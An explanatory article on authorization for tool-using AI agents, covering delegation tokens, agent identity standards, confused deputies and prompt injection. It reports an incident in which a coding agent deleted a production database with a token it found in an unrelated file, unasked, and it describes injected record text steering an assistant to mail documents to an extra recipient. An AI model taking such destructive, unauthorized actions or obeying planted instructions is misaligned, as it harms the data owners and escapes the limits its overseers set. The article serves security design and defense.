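# Delegated Authority for AI Agents: Identity, Scope and Environment Boundaries

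## Tool-using agents and the basic terms of access

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on the results. A tool is anything outside the model that the software can operate for it, such as a search engine, a mailbox, a database, a payment service or a command line. A model without tools produces only text, so a bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. An agent's output can delete a file or send money through an account that belongs to a person or organisation. Delegated authority is the part of the account owner's power to act that the agent exercises for them.

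Every program acts for someone, so computer security has dealt with delegated authority for half a century. Agents have reopened the subject, partly because there are so many of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of them built to take actions. Standards bodies have not settled how to treat such agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked industry how to identify agents, verify their identities and limit what they may do. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

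### The path of a tool call

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to prepare a report from the approved records, have it reviewed, and send the result to Alice, a contact at a partner firm. This example is lightly adapted from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research. The assistant has to fetch the records, write a draft, pass it to a second agent for review, and mail the reviewed version to Alice. Fetching the records takes at least one tool call, which follows much the same path as any other.

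The harness, the software around the model, sends the model the employee's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model responds with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the record-search tool and fills in its arguments. This text has no effect outside the model until the harness acts on it. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. The harness reads the arguments and sends a request to the records system with a credential, a secret or signed token that the service accepts as proof of identity or permission. The records system checks the credential, allows or refuses the request, and returns either the records or an error. The harness adds this result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model, which produces either another tool call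 or a final answer.

The developer does not always run the entire harness. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, sometimes several times, before the developer's software receives anything. The model can also use a credential without seeing it, because the harness can store the credential and attach it to each request. The model then works only with the tool's description and the result.

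Many harnesses reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools and data to models. The protocol's permission rules, *Authorization* (2026), describe software making requests on behalf of whoever owns the data. They make authorization optional, so whether anything checks permission on a connection depends on the people who built it. Those people also have more parties to consider than a user and an application. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) notes that a typical deployment may involve a user, a host program and several clients, across more than one organisation.

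### What the terms mean

A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority a system can represent, limit and record. Much of the vocabulary goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which calls the principal "the unit of accountability". The employee in the example is a principal, and so is the assistant if the company gives it its own identity.

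Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that request is allowed. When the records system verifies that a credential belongs to the company's assistant, it has authenticated the assistant, but it must still determine whether the assistant may read these records for this task.

Access is what an agent can technically reach or do, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. If the assistant's mail tool accepts any address, the assistant has access to send mail to any address, even if the employee authorised a message to only one. Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and the actions it has permission to take. Developers can easily lose sight of this distinction in practice because they often assume that connecting a tool also grants permission.

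A grant is the part of a principal's authority that the agent receives for a task, along with the conditions attached to it. In the example, the grant covers reading the approved records, showing the draft to the reviewer and sending the reviewed report to Alice. It cannot exceed what the employee may do, and company policy may narrow it further. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive action or widens the grant, such as the employee agreeing to a second recipient. The review is a condition of the grant, and it does not count as an approval if another agent carries it out, because an approval must come from a person.

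### A genuine credential and an unauthorised deletion

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* retells the account of PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. The deletion required a token, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The deletion took nine seconds, and the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at thirty hours.

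Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the service authenticated the request and honoured it as it would have honoured one from any script. The token had the widest scope Railway offers, covering everything in the account, so the request also passed any permission check the service made. However, Abdelwahab accepts that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database", and Crane had meant the token only for domains. The agent therefore had access to the production data but no authority to destroy it. The service could not detect this difference because it could compare the request only with the token, which carried no record of the task.

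Both accounts come from companies that have reason to defend themselves. Crane complains that Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. They agree on the facts that matter here: the token was genuine, it was far broader than its purpose required, and nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent's written "confession", which attributes the error to a guess that the deletion would affect only staging, is weaker evidence, because a model's explanation after the fact can be plausible without matching what led to the call.

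Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays such deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them. However, a token as broad as this one would still permit the request.

### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers, and two of them appear in nearly all later work on agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges needed to complete the job. The main reason is to limit the harm a program can do when it goes wrong. Restricting privileges also means fewer programs need auditing when somebody misuses one. In the paper's example of differing authority, an airline's reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for the flights they handle. The airline might withhold the list from the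 reservations clerk, if only to ensure that a police request for it reaches a manager.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that its designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. If a company withdraws an employee's right to a file at noon, the system should not rely on a check that succeeded at eleven to open the file at one.

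The two principles depend on each other, as the PocketOS case illustrates. Railway checked the request before running it, but the check accomplished little because the token allowed everything. Under least privilege, a token for managing domains could only have managed domains, and the deletion would have failed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight of their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves careful review, but may turn out to be harmless.

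### Why agents strain both principles

Least privilege requires someone to know in advance what access a job needs. An airline knows what a reservations clerk does. Access is even easier to set for an ordinary service account, the kind of identity companies have long given to automated programs, because the program is stable and its owners chose its resources beforehand. The user of an agent states a goal, and the agent chooses the operations while it runs. In the report task, the employee did not say whether the assistant should analyse the records on the company's own machines or upload them to a hosted analysis service. Either way may produce a good report, but an upload discloses the records to another party. Booth and colleagues treat it as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If the operator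 grants too little access, the agent stalls partway through legitimate work, but granting too much carries the risk that PocketOS took unknowingly.

People receive goals too. A new employee asked to prepare a report works out the steps along the way, and companies manage this by giving staff fairly broad access and relying on judgement, training and the threat of dismissal. Abdelwahab argues that agents lack this judgement, do not reliably distinguish production from staging, and tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. That view suits the company whose interface ran the deletion, but agents also differ from people in speed. The deletion took nine seconds, which left no time for a colleague to notice and step in, however good the agent's judgement.

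Complete mediation is difficult for a different reason: a single task crosses several boundaries, and each requires its own decision. Zhou and Zhang identify four in the report task. Reading a record requires access to the source. Using a hosted processor requires permission to disclose the records to it, and handing over the draft for review requires authority to share it with another principal. The final message must meet the conditions on content, recipient and approval. Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an assistant that is allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it anywhere. Checking only the opening request, or only whether the assistant finished the report, would miss most of these decisions.

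The remaining difficulty is that the employee's instruction, the tool descriptions and the contents of the records all reach the model in one conversation. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's software inserts tool definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions that accompanies a conversation, and a tool's result normally returns as a string of text for the model to interpret. If a record contains a sentence worded as an order, the model may follow it. Planting such sentences on purpose is called prompt injection. This undercuts the requirement to identify the source of every request, because the mail service can establish which program sent a message but not whether the employee's words or a stray line in a record led the model to propose it. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as "an input to authorization", a proposal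 that another part of the system has to judge.

### The layers of principals

Judging a proposal requires knowing whose authority is behind it, and an agent system usually has several possible sources of authority. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers, with legitimate authority originating at the top.

| Principal | General role | In the report task |
|---|---|---|
| User | Starts the task and is the source of legitimate authority for it | The employee |
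| Operator | Configures the agent, selects its tools, sets policy and supplies credentials | The employee's company |
| Main agent | Interprets the task, chooses tools and hands out subtasks | The assistant |
| Sub-agents | Carry out subtasks, sometimes with their own memory and credentials | The reviewing agent |
| Tool endpoints | Carry out the final operations | The records system, the hosted analysis service, the mail service |

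The grant names Alice, but she is in none of the layers and has no authority in the task. If she replied asking for more records, that would be a request from an outsider.

The user and the operator each limit what the other can authorize. An employee may ask for something that company policy forbids, and a company may give its assistant tools that the employee has no right to use. An assistant that is able to open the payroll system may therefore do so only if company policy allows it and the employee has a right to that access. The layers describe an order of authority, not the route messages take through a network. Real systems branch, and two agents may hand work to the same third agent.

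Tool endpoints come last in the order of authority, since they carry out what the other parties ask, yet they supply much of the text that shapes the agent's next step. For example, an assistant needs permission to read a mailbox, but strangers can leave text there for it to read.

The endpoint also receives the least information about the arrangement. When the reviewing agent fetches a record to check a figure, the employee, the company, the assistant and the reviewing agent are all involved in the request, but the records system may receive only one credential. The limits the system can enforce, and what its log can later show, depend on which of the four that credential identifies.

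## Acting as a user, for a user, or as itself

The assistant in the report example can request a record with one of three credentials. It impersonates the employee if it uses the employee's own session or token, acts as the employee's delegate if it uses a token that names them both, and acts as itself if it uses its own account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one token for another, defines an impersonator as "indistinguishable from" the user to the service, within the rights that the token covers. A delegate keeps a separate identity, and the fact that it represents someone else is visible to the service.

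| Credential | What the records system can check | What its log shows | What revocation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's session or token (impersonation) | Whether the employee may read the record | The employee read it | The assistant, and also the employee if they share a session |
| A token naming both (delegation) | Whether the employee may read the record, and whether this assistant may act for the employee | The assistant read it for the employee | This assistant's work for this employee |
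| The assistant's own account | Whether the assistant may read the record | The assistant read it | The assistant's work for everyone |

Each arrangement goes wrong differently when the records system does not receive the employee's limits. Under impersonation, the assistant gets all of the employee's access. The employee may have wanted it to read only the approved records, but the same session also opens the employee's mailbox and expense claims. Jones and colleagues allow for narrower impersonation tokens that cover few operations or work only once, but in practice people often hand over the whole login. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes this as a common way to connect agents to both personal and work accounts. Running an agent on a laptop under its owner's account has much the same effect, as does letting it operate a web browser in which the owner is logged in. South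 (2025), in the OpenID Foundation white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, considers the actions of an agent in such a browser nearly impossible to tell from the owner's.

An assistant with its own account can have more access than the person asking, because serving the whole company requires access to records that only some employees may see. A junior employee who cannot open the payroll file may get its contents by asking the assistant for a summary, unless the assistant's software checks the employee's rights. Checking rights is harder when an agent serves a group, because one answer in a chat channel reaches people with different permissions. South's white paper recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will read its output, but finds no popular protocol that supports shared agents. An agent's own account is better suited to work it does for no particular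 user, such as a nightly check of server logs.

A delegation token lets the records system apply the employee's limits and the assistant's together, but it carries only the limits that someone wrote into it. If the token names both parties and permits "reading records", the assistant can read every record open to the employee, including unapproved ones.

Many organisations use none of these arrangements. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secrets that a service accepts from anyone who holds them. A shared key doesn't identify the employee or the particular agent.

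### OAuth and token exchange

OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account at another service without handing over a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that needs to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar sends the traveller to an authorization server that the airline trusts. The traveller logs in there and agrees to the access, and the server issues the calendar an access token with a scope, such as reading itineraries, and usually an expiry time. The calendar presents the token with each request, even when the traveller is offline, and the airline's system checks it before answering. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds a token that describes the person who logged in. The scope records what the user agreed to, but the service still makes the access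 decision, as Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance*. The airline's own rules about who may see what therefore still apply.

Token exchange (RFC 8693) extends OAuth to programs that need a different token for the next service. An assistant acting for an employee sends the authorization server a subject token representing the employee and an actor token representing itself, and identifies the service it needs to call. The server validates both tokens and decides what to issue under its own policy. The employee's token can also include a field naming who may act for the employee, which the server can check before issuing a token. When a program sends only a subject token, as in one of the standard's examples, it gets an impersonation token.

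A delegation token for the report task might contain the following (the values are made up):

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "records-system",
  "sub": "employee-482",
  "act": { "sub": "report-assistant" },
  "scope": "records.read",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The "iss" line names the issuer, here the company's login service. "aud", for audience, names the service that should accept the token. "sub" is the subject, the employee whose authority the assistant is using, and "act" is the actor, the assistant itself. If the assistant passed the work on, the server could nest earlier actors inside "act" as a history. "scope" limits the assistant to reading records. "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here noon Universal Time on 5 December 2026. The issuer normally signs the token so that the records system can detect any alteration.

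Deleting the "act" line would turn this into an impersonation token with the same scope and expiry. The line adds no limit by itself, but it identifies the assistant as the one exercising the employee's authority, so the records system can apply any rule it has about the assistant. The token also omits most of the grant. It does not mention the approved records, the review or Alice.

Revoking the original token may also fail to revoke the one exchanged for it. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens. If the employee cancels the original at half past eleven, the exchanged token may work until noon unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. Short token lifetimes reduce this risk, and the tokens in the standard's examples last between a minute and an hour.

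Some corporate designs already use the mechanism. In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), an agent obtains a token for its user, then exchanges it for one addressed to the company's gateway. The login service adds the agent's name during the exchange. Practice varies between systems, and McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to record the actor. The draft would separate three things that services now often have to infer from one another: the registered software, the principal who authorises the action, and the actor who carries it out.

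### What an agent's identity refers to

The name "report-assistant" could refer to the model, the deployed product or the running process, which Otsuka and colleagues distinguish. The model is the trained artifact, and two deployments of the same model share this identity even if they behave differently. The deployed product is a model with particular instructions, tools and credentials, which its operator can change. The running process is one execution on one machine. The name could also refer more narrowly to a session, which is a single conversation or task.

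Existing technology is best at identifying the running process. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying software, issues short-lived certificates to programs after checking properties of the process that requests them. Such a certificate proves that a trusted process is at the other end of a connection, but not what the process will do next. OAuth is less exact. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a discussion at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, about how loosely OAuth's client identifiers distinguish a piece of software from a running instance of it.

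The choice matters most when something has to be blocked. Suppose 500 employees use the same assistant, and in one conversation it reads a record with planted instructions and starts requesting customer files that nobody asked for. The right response is to block that session. Blocking the product would cut off 499 people whose assistants are working properly. Blocking the process might cut off some of them too, and would fail if the harness resumed the conversation in a new process with a new certificate.

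If the requests come from a mistake in the assistant's standing instructions, ending one session does little because the next one starts with the same mistake. The company has to suspend the deployed product. If the fault lies in the model, other companies' products built on it are suspect too. If the assistant were impersonating the employee, the records system would receive only the employee's name, and in each of these cases it would block a person who had done nothing wrong.

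### The proposal of South and colleagues

In January 2025 South and colleagues proposed a way for a service to verify three facts about a request: that it comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the permission it needs. Their design relies on an OpenID Provider, a company such as Google that handles logins for other services. The user logs in to the provider, registers the agent there, and issues it a credential. The design uses three tokens:

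- The user's ID token describes the person. It is the same token that OpenID Connect already uses for everyday logins.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It may hold only a unique identifier, or it may add the system's documentation, capabilities, known limitations and relationships to other AI systems.
- The delegation token, which is new, authorises this agent to act for this user. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example by a cryptographic fingerprint of each, so that nobody can attach the permission to a different person or agent. It should specify when it expires or where a service can check for revocation. It can also state the scope, summarise the agent's goal and give an address for logs.

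The service grants access only after confirming that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a properly issued agent-ID token. The user signs the delegation here, whereas in RFC 8693 the authorization server writes it into the token that the server issues.

An agent's description can matter even when nobody is attacking the system. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's diagnostic agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that do not mention its limitations. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as having a doctor's full abilities and opens a record that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its routine caveat that it did not use all the information. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limitations, it could have requested a human review.

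The harder part of the proposal turns ordinary language into permissions. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which says what an agent may do ("draft a financial report"), from resource scoping, which says which files, tools and services it may use. People find tasks easier to describe, but computers can enforce limits on resources more reliably, because a folder is either on the list or not. The paper therefore uses a language model to translate and ordinary software to enforce:

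1. The user writes that the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders.
2. A language model converts this into formal rules that list the permitted project resources and deny a folder called "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them.

After that, even an agent that is following planted instructions cannot open the denied folder, because the software that controls access to the folder does not depend on the model's judgement. This protection is the proposal's main strength, but it does not require the new tokens, since any system with good file permissions could enforce the same rules.

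The weak point is the translation into rules. South and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer may miss a subtle error, that long policies are hard to check, and that an attacker could manipulate the model into writing overly permissive rules. Rules also go out of date. If someone later adds "financials2024" inside a permitted directory, a rule that denies access only to the 2023 folder will not cover it. The paper proposes a design but leaves testing of the translation to future work, so it provides no evidence that people would catch the mistakes.

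### NIST, the IETF and the OpenID Foundation in 2026

A NIST concept paper from February 2026 proposes a demonstration, not a new standard. Booth and colleagues plan to build example systems from commercial products in the labs of NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, and to publish a guide to what they did. The work would cover how to tell agents from people, authorise their actions, link them to the users who delegate to them, log what they do, and trace the prompts and data that reach them. The candidate standards already exist and include OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. The first phase would cover only agents inside organisations, not external agents from untrusted sources.

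*Back to the Future* draws on the responses. According to NIST, companies and identity vendors agree that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. Consumer agents are a harder problem. A shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is in the early stages of looking at credentials for such agents.

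A separate NIST request for information on securing agents drew similar answers. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among the supporters of distinct agent identities. Some of them have a commercial interest in that answer. Okta sells identity management, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. Two industry coalitions, whose comments Kotz summarises, asked for logs that separate what the human intended from what the agent did.

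NIST's project has not moved much beyond consultation. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), announces a summary of the comments, but NCCoE has yet to publish a draft project description. NIST (2026) has finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

At the IETF and the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, much of the work on agents consists of competing drafts. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. The one by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth, while Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. A third effort, the AI Identity Management System, belongs to the IETF's working group on identities for running software. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues described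 it as an architecture that combines existing standards and still has unfinished security sections. They judged the technology for authenticating software ready for production, but found that OAuth handles only a single step of delegation well.

Naming an agent in a token is easier than agreeing on how to limit it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, would require a token to identify whoever most recently delegated authority to the agent. It recommends a statement of purpose but makes constraints on the agent optional.

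### The argument for distinct identities

Ibrahim and Li, NIST and the OpenID Foundation's white paper all hold that agents should not pass as their users. Their reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Anyone investigating a harmful action needs to know whether a person or an agent carried it out, and which agent.
2. When an agent uses its user's credential, the service's log cannot supply this information.
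3. A service can hold an agent to different rules from its user only if it can tell the two apart.
4. Agents need different rules, because they act faster than people and may follow instructions planted in what they read.

It follows that an agent acting on someone's account should have an identity that the service can distinguish from the user's.

One reply to the second premise is that the harness can log every tool call itself. This helps the company that runs the agent, but the service would have to trust a log kept by the party under investigation. A better reply, to the third premise, is that an authorization server can issue the agent a narrow, short-lived impersonation token and revoke it without logging the user out, so much of the protection comes from limiting the token rather than identifying the agent. A separate identity adds a record of who acted and a way to recognise the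 same agent when it returns with a new token, which are real benefits but smaller than some advocates suggest.

A more basic objection is that a verified identity does not show that anyone wanted the action. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that identifies an agent cannot guarantee what it will do. If the token in the PocketOS case had named Cursor as well as the customer's account, Railway would have had a better log, but the deletion would still have gone through. Ibrahim and Li accept the objection and require two checks on every action, one on the agent's identity and one on the authority it has received for the task. The objection therefore refutes the claim that identifying agents makes them safe, but it does not refute the four premises.

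An agent's identifier can also expose its user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction would reveal much more than a log of visits to airline websites. If several services saw the same agent identifier, they could combine their records into a profile of the user. In South and colleagues' design, the OpenID Provider could build such a profile alone, because it handles every login and can follow the agent from service to service.

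The usual answer is to reveal less about the user. A provider can give each service a different pseudonym for the same user, and some cryptographic credentials let an agent prove that it has permission without disclosing whose agent it is. Flanagan notes that a service does not always need the name of the person who granted the authority. These methods add complexity, and South's white paper describes fitting them into existing identity standards as a significant challenge. They also help less when the task itself reveals who the user is, as booking a flight does.

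The hardest objection to answer is that services could use identification to turn agents away. An agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest ticket never sees an advertisement or an offer to upgrade, so an airline may prefer to block it, and a reliable label would make that easy. Supporters reply that websites already block suspected bots, including well-behaved agents, and that identification would give a site a reason to let some of them in. One IETF proposal, Web Bot Auth, would let an agent sign its web requests for this purpose. But a signature would not oblige a site to admit an agent, and a site could use signatures to refuse every agent except those of its business partners. The white paper itself predicts a two-tiered web, with access for identified agents and restrictions on anonymous ones.

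If an agent loses access when it identifies itself, its user has a reason to go back to sharing a password. NIST warns that impersonation will keep spreading among consumers unless the secure method is also the easy one. The incentives are different inside a company, which owns both the assistant and the records system, already knows who its employees are, and has nothing to gain by locking out its own agents. The argument for distinct identities is therefore much stronger for the assistant in the report task than for an agent shopping on the open web.

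## When an agent uses its authority for the wrong party

An agent can identify itself correctly and present a valid credential, yet still use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. A program that someone leads into doing this is called a confused deputy. The name comes from a 1970s incident that did not involve AI.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX.

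1. Hardy's team wanted the compiler to record which language features customers used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. They therefore gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX.
2. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
3. Tymshare kept its billing records in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it as the file for the debugging output.
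4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
5. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

Every check passed because the action it covered was allowed. The customer could run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler could write in SYSX. The system did not check whether the customer had a right to change BILL, because the request came from the compiler.

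Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Restricting output to the customer's own directory would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send it elsewhere. Blocking all writes to SYSX would have affected people with legitimate access there, and blocking only writes to BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the team added the permission for statistics. After that, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer who ran it, and no way to specify which to use for each file.

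*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this kind of authority ambient, meaning that a program exercises it without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to enter. The compiler's permission applied to any file it opened in SYSX, for any purpose. An agent that runs on a laptop under its owner's account likewise has ambient authority over the owner's files. Its commands run with the owner's permissions whether the agent is following the owner's request or an instruction in text it has just read.

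Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would give it another for the file that should receive the debugging output. Typing the name BILL would then have no effect, because a name carries no authority and the customer has no capability for BILL. Tymshare had first tried a smaller change, a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

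In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities alone cannot guarantee that a program is free from confused deputy attacks. Their paper, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, also gave what they believe is the first formal definition of such a program. An outsider may not need to name a resource if they can influence the deputy's choice among its own capabilities. Capabilities stop all the attacks only under restrictions that would make a programming language nearly useless. Rajani and colleagues found that tracking provenance, meaning where each value came from, gave the same protection with fewer restrictions.

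Prompt injection works through this kind of influence. Even if the assistant in the report task held separate capabilities for mailing Alice and a second contact, Bob, a sentence in a record might lead it to use the one for Bob.

### Tokens that reach the wrong server

Writers on agents use "confused deputy" for two failures that need different remedies. In the protocol form, a server accepts or forwards a token meant for another server. In the content form, the agent reads text that changes how it uses the authority the user gave it.

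Suppose the company's login service issues the assistant a token for the hosted analysis service, which forwards it to the records system. If the records system checks only that the login service issued the token, the analysis service can read records as if it were the assistant, though nobody gave it that right.

The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol address this by binding each token to one server. When requesting a token, the client, here the assistant's software, must name the server it intends to call. An authorization server that supports the feature writes that name into the token as its audience. The receiving server must reject any token issued for a different audience. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires a server that calls another service to obtain a separate token for it, and forbids passing on the one it received.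 The analysis service would therefore have to request its own access to the records, and the company could refuse.

This binding predates the revision of 28 July 2026. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, dates the requirement to name the server to June 2025. The new revision mainly tightens the client's side of the exchange. A client may deal with several authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a code or token issued by a legitimate one. The client must now compare the issuer named in each response with the one it expected. The previous version only encouraged this check, according to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026).

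Authorization servers do not yet have to include their names in their responses. If a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without checking which server responded. The protocol's maintainers expect a later revision to close this gap.

The July revision also deprecates an older way for unknown clients to register themselves and clarifies that a client should keep its earlier permissions when it asks for more. Tabata counts six refinements to authorization and finds no fundamentally new concept among them.

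None of these rules affects the content form. Suppose every party follows them, and one of the approved records contains a request to send a copy to Bob. The assistant treats the request as part of its job and calls the mail tool with the intended recipient's address and Bob's. The token it uses comes from the right issuer, names the mail service as its audience, has not expired and permits sending mail. The mail service accepts it, as the protocol requires.

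In Hardy's case, the compiler's permission to write in SYSX corresponds to the assistant's permission to send mail, and the customer who typed BILL corresponds to the author of the record.

### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

Developers often treat prompt injection as a weakness of the model, to be cured by better training or a filter that detects suspicious text. Surapani and colleagues classify it as an authorization bypass as well, in which untrusted content from a tool borrows the user's authority. The argument for this view runs as follows:

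1. The author of the record has no right to send the company's documents to Bob.
2. The author's sentence can send them only because the assistant has the employee's authority to send mail. Without a mail tool, the same model could at worst write a bad draft.
3. The message goes out because nothing between the model and the mail service compares it with the grant.

The model made a mistake, but the system also let a party without authority trigger an action that required authority. A check outside the model would have stopped the message.

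Such a check also offers a stronger guarantee than a filter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes content inspection as an arms race in which every detector invites a new evasion. Treating the problem as one of authorization also covers mistakes that involve no attacker. If the record's author honestly believed that Bob should receive the report, or the model concluded this on its own, the disclosure would still be unauthorized.

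The authorization view does not cover every harm. A planted sentence might cause the assistant to leave the worst figures out of the report, which would still go to Alice as the grant allows. The report would pass an authorization check, so a model that resists such sentences is still useful.

Zhou and Zhang provide a useful test of the argument. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send the report to "our contact at the partner firm", and the company directory lists this contact as Alice and gives her address. A rule against acting on anything that tools return would make the task impossible, because the employee did not give the assistant the address. But the directory only provides evidence about which recipient the employee meant, and the grant already permits sending the report to that person. Following the instruction in the document to copy in Bob would treat the document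 as having authority to change the grant.

This distinction depends on which decisions a source may influence, which neither its general trustworthiness nor the form of its text determines. Even a perfectly reliable directory has no authority to add a recipient. A source limited to answering "yes" or "no" can still cause an agent to release a confidential draft if the question is whether someone has approved it, so the answer must come from a party entitled to approve. A user can also give a source some authority in advance, for example by telling the agent to carry out the items on a manager's task list if they fall within a fixed set of actions.

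The authorization view passes the test because it explains why the assistant should use Alice's address but refuse to copy in Bob. A filter for malicious text would struggle to make that distinction, since a request to copy in a colleague looks ordinary. But if an outsider changed Alice's entry in the directory, the assistant would send the report to the wrong address without the directory exceeding its authority. Preventing that requires control over who can edit the directory.

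To apply the distinction, a system needs a record of who passed authority to whom and another of where the content behind each request came from. Surapani and colleagues propose evaluating the two records together when the agent calls a tool. Delegation tokens supply part of the first record, and two research systems, CaMeL and Fides, supply the second.

### How CaMeL and Fides track values

Both systems build on a pattern that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In it, one model plans the work and calls tools without reading untrusted data. A second, quarantined model reads that data but cannot call tools, and only returns values such as a date or a summary.

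In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al.), the planning model turns the user's request into a Python program before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against a policy before each tool call. For the report task, the program would fetch the records, have the quarantined model write a draft, obtain the review, look up Alice's address and send the report. The sentence about Bob might influence the quarantined model, but that model could only affect the draft's text, and no step of the program sends mail to Bob. If the program did take a recipient from a record, the interpreter would track the address back to that record, and the policy could block the call.

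Fides, from Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses its next step after each result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data takes the stricter label of each kind. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, the rule for readers is:

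R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If the employee, a colleague and Alice may read one record, but only the employee and the colleague may read another, then Alice is not allowed to read a summary of both.

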